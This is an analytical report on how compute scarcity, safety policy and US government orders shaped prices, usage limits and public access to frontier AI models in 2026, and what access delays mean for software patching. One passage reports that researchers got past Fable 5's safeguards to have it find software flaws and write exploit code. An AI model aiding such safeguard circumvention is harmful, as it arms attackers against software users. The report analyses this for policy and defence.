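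Anthropic's prices have both fallen and risen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. Claude Opus 4 cost $75 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 cost $25, according to *AI API Pricing June 2026* (2026). Mythos Preview then cost more than $100, based on Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's June launch price of $50 was less than half Mythos Preview's price.

These prices belong to different models, so OpenAI's increases do not show that a given quality of work became more expensive. OpenAI also sold a "Pro" version of GPT-5.2 for $168 per million output tokens, over four times Astra's current price. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and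 cost less than a third as much to run, although the price of output tokens had fallen by only 20%. The rest of the saving presumably came from using fewer tokens and from cached input, which became 60% cheaper.

### Did more expensive chips raise token prices?

B200 spot rents rose by 28% between May and November on Silicon Data's index, but list prices for the leading models show no sign of that increase after May. *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (DoNews, 2026) cites remarks by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, that token costs fell by nearly 60% over roughly the same months. The source is weak because DoNews labels the item as AI-generated, and "cost" could mean either the expense of producing a token or the price customers pay.

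If Kress meant the expense, companies that rented B200s at spot rates must have got about 3.2 times as many tokens from each chip-hour in November as in May (1.28 ÷ 0.4). The figure is 3.7 if we use Ornn's B200 price, which rose 48% (1.48 ÷ 0.4).

Software can produce gains of that size for a particular model. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Slashes DeepSeek v4 Token Costs By Up To 5x*, reports a reduction of up to fivefold on the same Blackwell chips within about a month of the model's launch. Hart (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token*, reports that new software cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.11 to $0.02 in two months for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average chip probably improved less, because Nvidia benefits from publicity for results like these and the gains come soon after a launch, when the software still has a lot of room to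 improve.

Customers can also lower their average token price by moving some of their work to a cheaper model. A company that moves half of its output tokens from Astra to Sol pays an average of $25 per million instead of $40, or 38% less, with no change in either model's price. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that businesses can "use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done."

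Some evidence suggests that providers passed on higher costs earlier in the year. Global Times says the price cuts in China followed a period of increases, which would fit the chip shortage of early 2026. But DeepSeek and others cut their prices in May and June, and B200 rental prices then rose to a new peak in November.

### Who paid for the expensive chips?

Anthropic's securities filing suggests that the company absorbed much of the extra cost. According to Sacra's account of the filing, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or 1.72 times spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than its usual supply. Much of that compute probably came from SpaceX's short-notice leases.

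At the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion on compute in the third quarter. It spent nearly $9.9 billion. To recover the extra $1.7 billion from customers, it would have had to raise prices by about 10%, assuming they kept using the models as much.

Anthropic lowered prices instead, and estimated that the cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that amount back raises the ratio only to 1.78, so the price cuts explain about a sixth of the decline. Compute spending also covers training and research, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to serving customers.

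A company can keep its prices unchanged for a while as chip rents rise if its profit margin is large enough. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, so serving customers cost about 56 cents per dollar of revenue. If all of that went on chips, a 28% increase in rents would raise the cost to about 72 cents, and Anthropic would still make a gross profit at the old price. If rents doubled, the cost would be about $1.12, and Anthropic would have to charge more, limit use, get more tokens from each chip or accept a loss.

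Competition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to accept lower margins. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between the two companies. *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, August 2026) reports that strong low-cost models were already pushing companies to cut prices.

Subsidies also hide costs from users. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that AI use was still partly subsidised and that shareholders would demand more realistic prices. If so, customers may eventually bear chip costs that investors covered in 2026. Anthropic went public in November and has not raised its list prices, but it is too soon to tell whether it will.

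### Limits instead of higher prices

Subscription fees have hardly changed. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro cost $20 a month, and OpenAI and Anthropic have added more expensive plans with higher limits rather than raising the basic fee. With a fixed fee, a provider has to ration scarce chips in another way. If it cuts the usage allowance by a quarter, a subscriber who uses all of it pays a third more per token.

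In late March 2026, Anthropic restricted usage more tightly on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, on top of its existing weekly limits. It also encouraged customers to work outside peak hours, when chips were less busy. LongYield (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* that demand was starting to exceed the available chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers facing usage limits and outages. According to The Economist, the outages averaged about 30 minutes a day in April, or around 2% of the time.

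Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave unexpected growth as the reason. According to AI Productivity, which draws on a CNBC report, the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing 80-fold. It could not buy and install chips fast enough to keep up.

*Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute* reports that a Memphis data centre with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs allowed Anthropic to raise its usage limits in May. This is unusually direct evidence that a lack of compute had been limiting existing subscribers' use, because adding more let them use the models more at the same monthly price. Anthropic was renting the site from SpaceX, so this was probably some of the expensive compute that later reduced its profit margin.

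Other companies cut back in March and April:

- OpenAI abruptly closed Sora, its video generator, in March. The Economist reports that it wanted the computing power for more profitable uses. Sora's users lost the tool entirely, whatever they might have paid for it.
- GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, stopped accepting new subscriptions to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 20 April. Existing subscribers kept their access, as Moonshot AI's did in July.

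Product launches are harder to interpret. Anthropic initially planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge separately for it (Romão, *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*). By November, Fable 5.2 came with every paid plan. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to an announcement quoted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). A gradual launch can keep demand within the capacity of the available chips, but it also gives a company time to look for safety problems, so without a stated reason it is weak evidence of a shortage.

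### What three users can do

Free users can ask ordinary questions but usually can't choose the best model. At launch, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were listed only for paid plans. OpenAI has tested advertising in its free and cheapest paid plans, so free users may bring in some revenue.

The number of users helps explain why companies keep their largest models out of free plans. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. If each ChatGPT user asked ten questions of average OpenRouter length a week, answering them for a year would cost about $50 billion at Astra's list price, $12.5 billion at Sol's and $0.6 billion at Luna's. OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $40 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

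List prices overstate these costs because they include profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is 50%, which would halve all three figures. People's everyday questions are probably also shorter than the requests that developers send through OpenRouter. But Astra would still cost 80 times as much as Luna. Cheaper chips could allow OpenAI to raise free users' limits or give them a better model, but its costs would have to fall a lot for it to give everyone unlimited use of its best one.

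The $20 ChatGPT Plus plan gives subscribers the best models for some work. It includes GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer professional tasks. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes both Astra and Sol as in preview in ChatGPT Work. In ordinary chat, however, "GPT-6" is the smaller Sol model and "GPT-6 Pro" is Astra, according to OpenAI's autumn rate card. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Pro came with the $100 and $200 plans and business accounts, with a cap on messages.

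Claude Pro includes Fable 5.2, but Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The $100 and $200 Claude Max plans mainly provide higher usage limits.

At list prices, $20 buys about 250 average requests to Astra or 1,000 to Sol. A $20 subscription may allow more or fewer, because each company sets its own limits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* points out that the new models use fewer tokens on demanding tasks, so subscribers can do more within the same limits. Better software can therefore increase what a $20 plan provides without new chips.

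**An engineer with $300 a day** can choose any model and keep several agents working. Epoch AI calculates what this budget buys if each request has 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with 80% of the input already in the cache. The table shows Epoch AI's May results for Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, along with results calculated the same way from December prices.

| Model | Output tokens for $300 |
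|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (May) | 5 million |
| Kimi K2.6 (May) | 25 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 3.4 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 3.6 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (December) | 13.6 million |

At 35 tokens per second, writing 3.4 million tokens takes 27 hours, so the engineer could keep three Astra agents writing nonstop through an eight-hour day. The engineer would spend a Plus subscriber's monthly fee in 32 minutes, and about $66,000 over 220 working days.

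An engineer who always used the best model got about 30% fewer tokens for $300 in December than in May, though from a much better model. One who switched to Sol got nearly three times as many tokens for $300 as they had with Opus 4.7.

Customers who pay for what they use provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions provided 21%. Over the year to September, about 11,900 large customers accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones accounted for the rest. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to protect large customers' access first when chips are scarce, although the filing does not show how it divides its chips among its customers.

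### Has scarcity pushed everyday users to smaller models?

In May, Epoch AI predicted that scarcity would raise the price of the largest models and that everyday users would move to smaller models that kept improving. The prediction about smaller models has been more accurate.

Smaller models became cheaper and better during the autumn. Yotta Labs reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September at half the price of the models they replaced. In November GPT-6.2 Sol cost the same as GPT-6 Sol, and it nearly matched Astra on one measure in the FrontierCode 2.0 coding test. Cheap models were already popular. In one week of August, Luna's predecessor was third on OpenRouter by tokens processed, and Anthropic's more expensive Opus 5 was ninth.

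But scarcity may not be why people moved to smaller models. Kharazian found that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. These companies could afford large models, and many seem to have found that smaller ones were good enough. If high prices had forced them off the largest models, the price of those models should have been rising.

Between June and November, the price of Anthropic's most capable general model fell from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much as either. OpenAI raised the price of its flagship between spring and September, as Epoch AI would have expected, but GPT-6 Astra was also much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then cut the price while B200 rents were still close to their peak.

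A lack of demand doesn't explain these cuts. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. That is still very fast, but the slowdown may have made both companies keener to compete on price.

Prices for long requests also count against the prediction, because Epoch AI expected such requests to be the scarcest kind. OpenAI used to double the input price of GPT-6 Astra for long requests, but now lists a single price. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens, but its Gemini 4 prices don't depend on length. Newer models may process long texts more efficiently, but a provider struggling to serve long requests would have little reason to drop the surcharge.

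Epoch AI could reply that token prices don't reflect the whole effect. Anthropic's limits in the spring effectively raised prices for its subscribers, and they came when the shortage was worst. Fable 5.2 may also be smaller than Mythos Preview, in which case the price per unit of computing could have risen even as the price per token fell. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the models' sizes well enough to check this.

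A clearer test would follow one model, or several of known size, while chips stay scarce. It would count against Epoch AI's prediction if their prices kept falling and usage limits kept rising. The prediction would also fail if free and $20 users lost much of their access, or if the small models they used stopped improving. Lower prices after a glut of chips would not count against it, since it covers only a period when demand exceeds supply.

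## When the public cannot use a model, is compute the reason?

Prices and usage limits matter only once a company is selling a model. For parts of 2026, most customers could not buy some of the most capable models at any price. Compute was the reason only if more chips alone would have let them buy those models sooner.

### A week's wait for GPT-4.5

In an older case, a chip shortage did delay access. On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to subscribers who paid $200 a month and told those who paid $20 to wait. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had grown a lot and was "out of GPUs", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*. He promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then open the model to the $20 plan. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had meant to release it to both groups at once.

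More chips would clearly have helped here. OpenAI wanted to serve these customers and said when the chips would arrive. It had little to gain from withholding a finished product from paying customers, even if companies may like to announce that demand exceeds supply. But OpenAI chose who had to wait, serving its highest-paying subscribers first when it could have given everyone a small allowance.

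### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave a different reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that only about 50 organisations would get the model, to find and fix flaws in their own software. It would release models this capable to the public only once safeguards could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with such safeguards, 63 days later.

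Anthropic also considered cost. In drafts of the announcement exposed by a data leak in March, the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it "much more efficient before any general release," according to The Decoder. Anthropic also cited cybersecurity as a reason for caution in the drafts, as Fortune (2026) reported when it revealed the leak. But in the April announcement, the company tied general release only to safeguards.

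*Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, points out that restricting access to Mythos helped Anthropic in two other ways. It saved chips for existing customers, whom the company was already struggling to serve. It also made the model harder for rivals to distil, which helped Anthropic keep its prices up. The essay still argues that even if Mythos was not a major security threat, a later model would be.

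These benefits made it easier for Anthropic to wait, but they are not evidence that more chips would have ended the wait. A company that is short of chips can charge more. Anthropic had already set a high price of $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, but it would not sell the model to companies outside the programme even at that price.

Better evidence came in June, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for both, and they should cost about the same to run. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, which had some of Fable 5's safeguards removed. For the latest pair, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price equal to Fable 5.2's and still limits access to vetted security teams and life scientists. A chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic sells one version to everyone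 and the other only to vetted customers.

The comparison is less conclusive for Mythos Preview, which cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5. Anthropic may have needed both a cheaper model and better safeguards before it could serve the public. In that case, neither extra chips nor better safeguards alone would have been enough.

The timing of Fable 5's release is also a little odd. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 seven days later. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. Anthropic had also just filed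 confidentially to go public, so it had a commercial reason to launch soon.

### Seventy more companies

Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, to about 70 more companies. The White House objected, partly over security and partly because officials worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve those companies without interfering with the government's own use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that AI adviser David Sacks was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors.

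Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). That was probably true for these 70 companies, though hardly for Anthropic as a whole, which had been limiting its subscribers' use at busy times since March. Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million of free use for the programme, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 partners. At the same rate, 70 more would have used $140 million at list prices. Anthropic's total compute spending in the second quarter was about $5.5 billion, based on the revenue figures in its securities filing. Some companies might have used far more than their free allowance, but Anthropic could have capped their use.

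In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as it first proposed. It probably had more chips by then, but government approval seems to have mattered more.

### Withdrawn by order

On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

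The order used export-control powers, and the government gave few details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who got around the model's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, is available for anyone to download. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

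Anthropic is not neutral, but outsiders also had doubts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and notes that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. The two had been in a legal dispute over military use of Anthropic's models since early in the year.

Neither motive concerns chips. Anthropic already had machines serving Fable 5, so more machines would not have helped. A reliable way for American users to prove their nationality might have been enough to give them access.

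On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that it lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless coding requests, which made the model slightly less useful.

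### The next limit was chips

Compute began to affect public access to Fable 5 once Anthropic had permission to sell it. At the June launch, customers who paid by the token had full access immediately, but Anthropic planned to remove the model from subscriptions after two weeks. When Fable 5 came back in July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a limited time.

From 20 July, Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans and gave $20 Pro subscribers a single $100 credit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes Anthropic's original plan to worries about compute capacity and the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder also suspects competition, since Sol performed about as well for a third of the cost. Pro subscribers can choose the newer Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on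 your plan* explains that they pay for it by use, on top of the monthly fee.

With more chips, Anthropic would probably have put Fable 5 in the $20 plan sooner, because it said it would restore the model to subscriptions when capacity allowed. But it improved access for Max subscribers before the shortage ended, in response to a rival's launch. Anthropic could move some chips between customers, and it favored those most likely to leave.

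### GPT-5.6 and the White House

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government was still working out how to test the security of new models.

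On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes the company on the government's role: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." By mid-July GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with Fable 5 for subscribers, so the restriction seems to have lasted three weeks at most.

*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) lists three versions of the model, the smallest of which, Luna, was fast and cheap. OpenAI held back all three. A shortage of chips doesn't seem to explain this, because a company that wanted to save chips would have released Luna to everyone and held back Sol.

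OpenAI treated the limit as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), whereas Anthropic had received an order. The difference may have been small in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the framework the government completed in August is also voluntary in name only. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that under the June executive order behind the framework, developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Waiting for that review can delay a model's public release by up to a month, however many chips the company has.

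### Models that stay inside the company

Every frontier model is available only to its developer for some time. The supply of chips affects how long this lasts, because developers need them for both research and customers. A large training run occupies a whole cluster for weeks. Customers need chips the moment they ask a question, so a provider also has to keep some free for busy hours. Experiments can use those chips at night, but a large training run can't easily stop each morning to free them.

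Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in remarks quoted by Stratechery that new GPUs go first to the company's own products, such as Copilot, and then to research. Customers of its Azure cloud get the remainder. She said Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the two previous quarters. Azure customers were therefore short of chips partly because Microsoft kept some for its own products and research.

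AI developers publish much less about this. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers. If a company with that split moved a tenth of its research chips to serving customers, it could handle about 10% more requests. Its research would slow by about 5% (0.9^0.45 ≈ 0.95) under Tadepalli's rough formula, in which research progress rises with compute to the power of 0.45. That slowdown is minor for a company with frustrated customers, but serious for one that thinks a rival is about to overtake it. Willison wondered in July whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions.

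The shortage affects a company's own staff least, because a few thousand employees need far fewer chips than a billion users. A developer can therefore use a model internally even when it lacks the chips to offer it to everyone. In that case compute is a real barrier to public access, but the developer may also be testing the model, fixing its safeguards or keeping it away from rivals. Mythos in March 2026 is consistent with all of these explanations. If a model has not leaked, outsiders usually can't tell which reason matters most, or even that the model exists.

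### Having access and making use of it

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Two of them made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), using the history of electric motors. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines and the work, which took decades.

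If they are right, many people could have access to a frontier model and get little from it, and more chips would not help them much. Adoption figures are a rough test of this. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, only about a seventh of the world's population, even though free chatbots have existed since 2022. If price were the main obstacle, nearly everyone with a phone and a connection should be using one by now.

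Some people who don't use AI have no internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Only 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Even if everyone online in low-income countries used AI, more than three-quarters of the people there would not.

Connectivity explains much less of the difference in AI use between rich countries. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Both countries are wealthy and well connected, and the United States has far more AI chips than any other country. The estimates come from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for differences between countries, so they are probably least reliable where most people use phones.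 Still, it is hard to attribute a gap this large to price when free versions are available.

Price does matter to some people. Microsoft also found that DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. A plan that is affordable in New York can be a large expense in Nairobi, and a free one helps people without a bank card. Cheaper chips may therefore widen access in poorer countries, as long as providers use the savings to improve their free plans.

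Education seems to affect who uses a chatbot even where everyone can get the same free product. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with no more than a high school education. Graduates are more likely to have desk jobs, so the gap partly reflects how useful a chatbot is to them. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in occupations where ChatGPT could save time, and found that employers' restrictions and a need for training often held them back from using it.

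In an experiment in Kenya, Otis and colleagues removed price as an obstacle by giving some small-business owners free advice from GPT-4 through WhatsApp, which they already used, and compared them with owners who did not get it. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. These two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

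A better model might give struggling owners fewer bad suggestions, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026. Adoption figures also count any use of a chatbot, even one with an old or weak model. They are good evidence that most non-users stay away from AI for reasons other than expensive chips, but they provide little evidence about people who already use it and want a better model.

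In the table, "ability to use" includes an internet connection, skills and an employer's permission. A dash means there is little sign that the constraint mattered.

| Case | Compute | Safety policy | Law or government | Commercial choice | Ability to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 for $20 subscribers, about a week in 2025 | Binding | – | – | Decided who waited | – |
| Mythos-class models for the public, 7 April to 9 June 2026 | Possible second limit | Probably binding | – | Possible | – |
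| Mythos Preview for 70 more companies, spring 2026 | Disputed, probably not binding | – | Binding | – | – |
| Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | – | – | Binding | – | – |
| Fable 5 within the $20 Claude plan, from 20 July 2026 | Probably binding | – | – | Decided who paid extra | – |
| GPT-5.6, up to three weeks from 26 June 2026 | – | – | Binding | – | – |
| Models kept for internal use | Unknown | Unknown | Can add up to 30 days | Unknown | – |
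| People without internet access | – | – | – | – | Binding |
| People online who do not use AI | Small effect through free plans | – | – | Small effect through prices | Probably binding for many |

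## What does the delay in access mean for safety and for the concentration of power?

In 2026, a new frontier capability typically took between a few months and a year to reach models that anyone could download or run at home. That delay can keep a hacking tool from criminals, but also from a hospital that wants to test its own network. Whether the delay makes people safer depends on who has to wait and what others do in the meantime.

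### Time to prepare

Because frontier models need so much compute, the developers with the largest budgets usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between that discovery and the capability's spread to malicious actors. They want governments to use this period to find out what the new models can do and to build defences. Governments could require leading developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. They could also restrict the physical things an attacker needs, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

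In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls a similar window an "adaptation buffer". It starts once people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it. Society can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by delaying the capability's spread. For instance, some AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, which can give a warning while that help is still slight.

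High running costs can also delay AI's effects on the economy. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the first AI systems to match human workers might need so much compute that they cost more than the workers. Officials and safety researchers could then study the systems before they became cheap enough to transform the economy. Expensive chips can also slow developers who are trying to catch up, though doubling chip rental prices probably delays them by less than five months.

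### Is that long enough to patch software?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, and describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to software defenders first. Counting from 7 April, that time would have ended between August and November.

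The delay may have lasted longer, because AISI warns that open models may not repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in ability. It may also have been shorter, since Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Niels Provos demonstrated that frontier-level hacking skills were already within reach with a good harness, the software that directs a model through a task.

Four months is usually enough to fix a single flaw. Anthropic found that a serious flaw discovered by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Users then have to install the patch. The median time to fully patch a flaw is 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), on an annual report from the telecoms company Verizon that covered 13,000 organisations. Together, the two steps take about eight weeks. If the developer needs all of the 90 days that the industry normally allows before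 a flaw becomes public, the total rises to 19 weeks, a little over four months.

But many organisations are much slower than the median. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts each occurrence of such a flaw separately and finds 35% still open after four weeks. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of a fix soon. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the data and sells security tools, so it benefits when patching looks slow. Organisations were already falling behind before the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting added to their work.

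The number of new flaws is a bigger problem. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had been able to check only about 6,000. At that pace, checking the rest would take 23 months, even if the models found nothing new. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly.

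VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among almost 38,000 findings by early November, but maintainers had not yet received most of those findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but not marked as fixed, which means they had fixed about 4% of the flaws they received.

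Even 4% is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public list covers only open-source projects and omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Some reports also need no fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

Organisations with their own engineers moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. A four-month buffer therefore seems long enough for a well-staffed software company, but even twelve months may be too short for a volunteer project or a hospital with old equipment.

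AI may eventually make patching faster too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else. Newer models may do better, but an engineer still has to check that a patch is safe to install.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares an unused buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy. That policy kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated, and many died when it ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to identify the most exposed defenders, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. An American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber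 Defenders* recommends that every organisation that uses business software strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. The patching figures suggest that many would take longer.

Preparation may help less against other dangers. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent biological model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment can also take much longer to produce than software patches. Toner is even less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

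### Counting chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI through its chips because large clusters use too much electricity to hide easily, computing power is easy to measure, and only a few companies can make advanced chips. A government could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep a register of chips, or require several parties to approve a risky run. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies already relies on counting, with a limit equal to about 760 H100s.

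This works best when the aim is to watch the frontier. Toner distinguishes this from keeping a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling real nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a genuine physical bottleneck.

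Once a capable model runs on home hardware, nobody can monitor its use through a data centre, and its developers can no longer see the questions or block the answers. Misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may still be detected, because someone who gets a recipe from a private model has to buy materials and equipment, and sellers can check those orders. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* therefore goes too far in concluding that running models at home ends the detection of such misuse.

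High chip prices don't prevent occasional misuse. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models. The two open models fell well short of completing the attack, but a more capable open model need not cost much more per attempt.

Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. The table shows how many users or agents Kimi K2.6 could serve at 64 tokens per second each, based on SemiAnalysis's measurements and late-November rental prices.

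| Hardware | Copies running at once | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer with 256 GB of memory | 1, compressed and much slower | – |
| Eight B200s | About 50 | $76 an hour |
| Rack with 72 GB200s | About 1,100 | $685 an hour |
| 100,000 GB200s | About 1.6 million | About $950,000 an hour |

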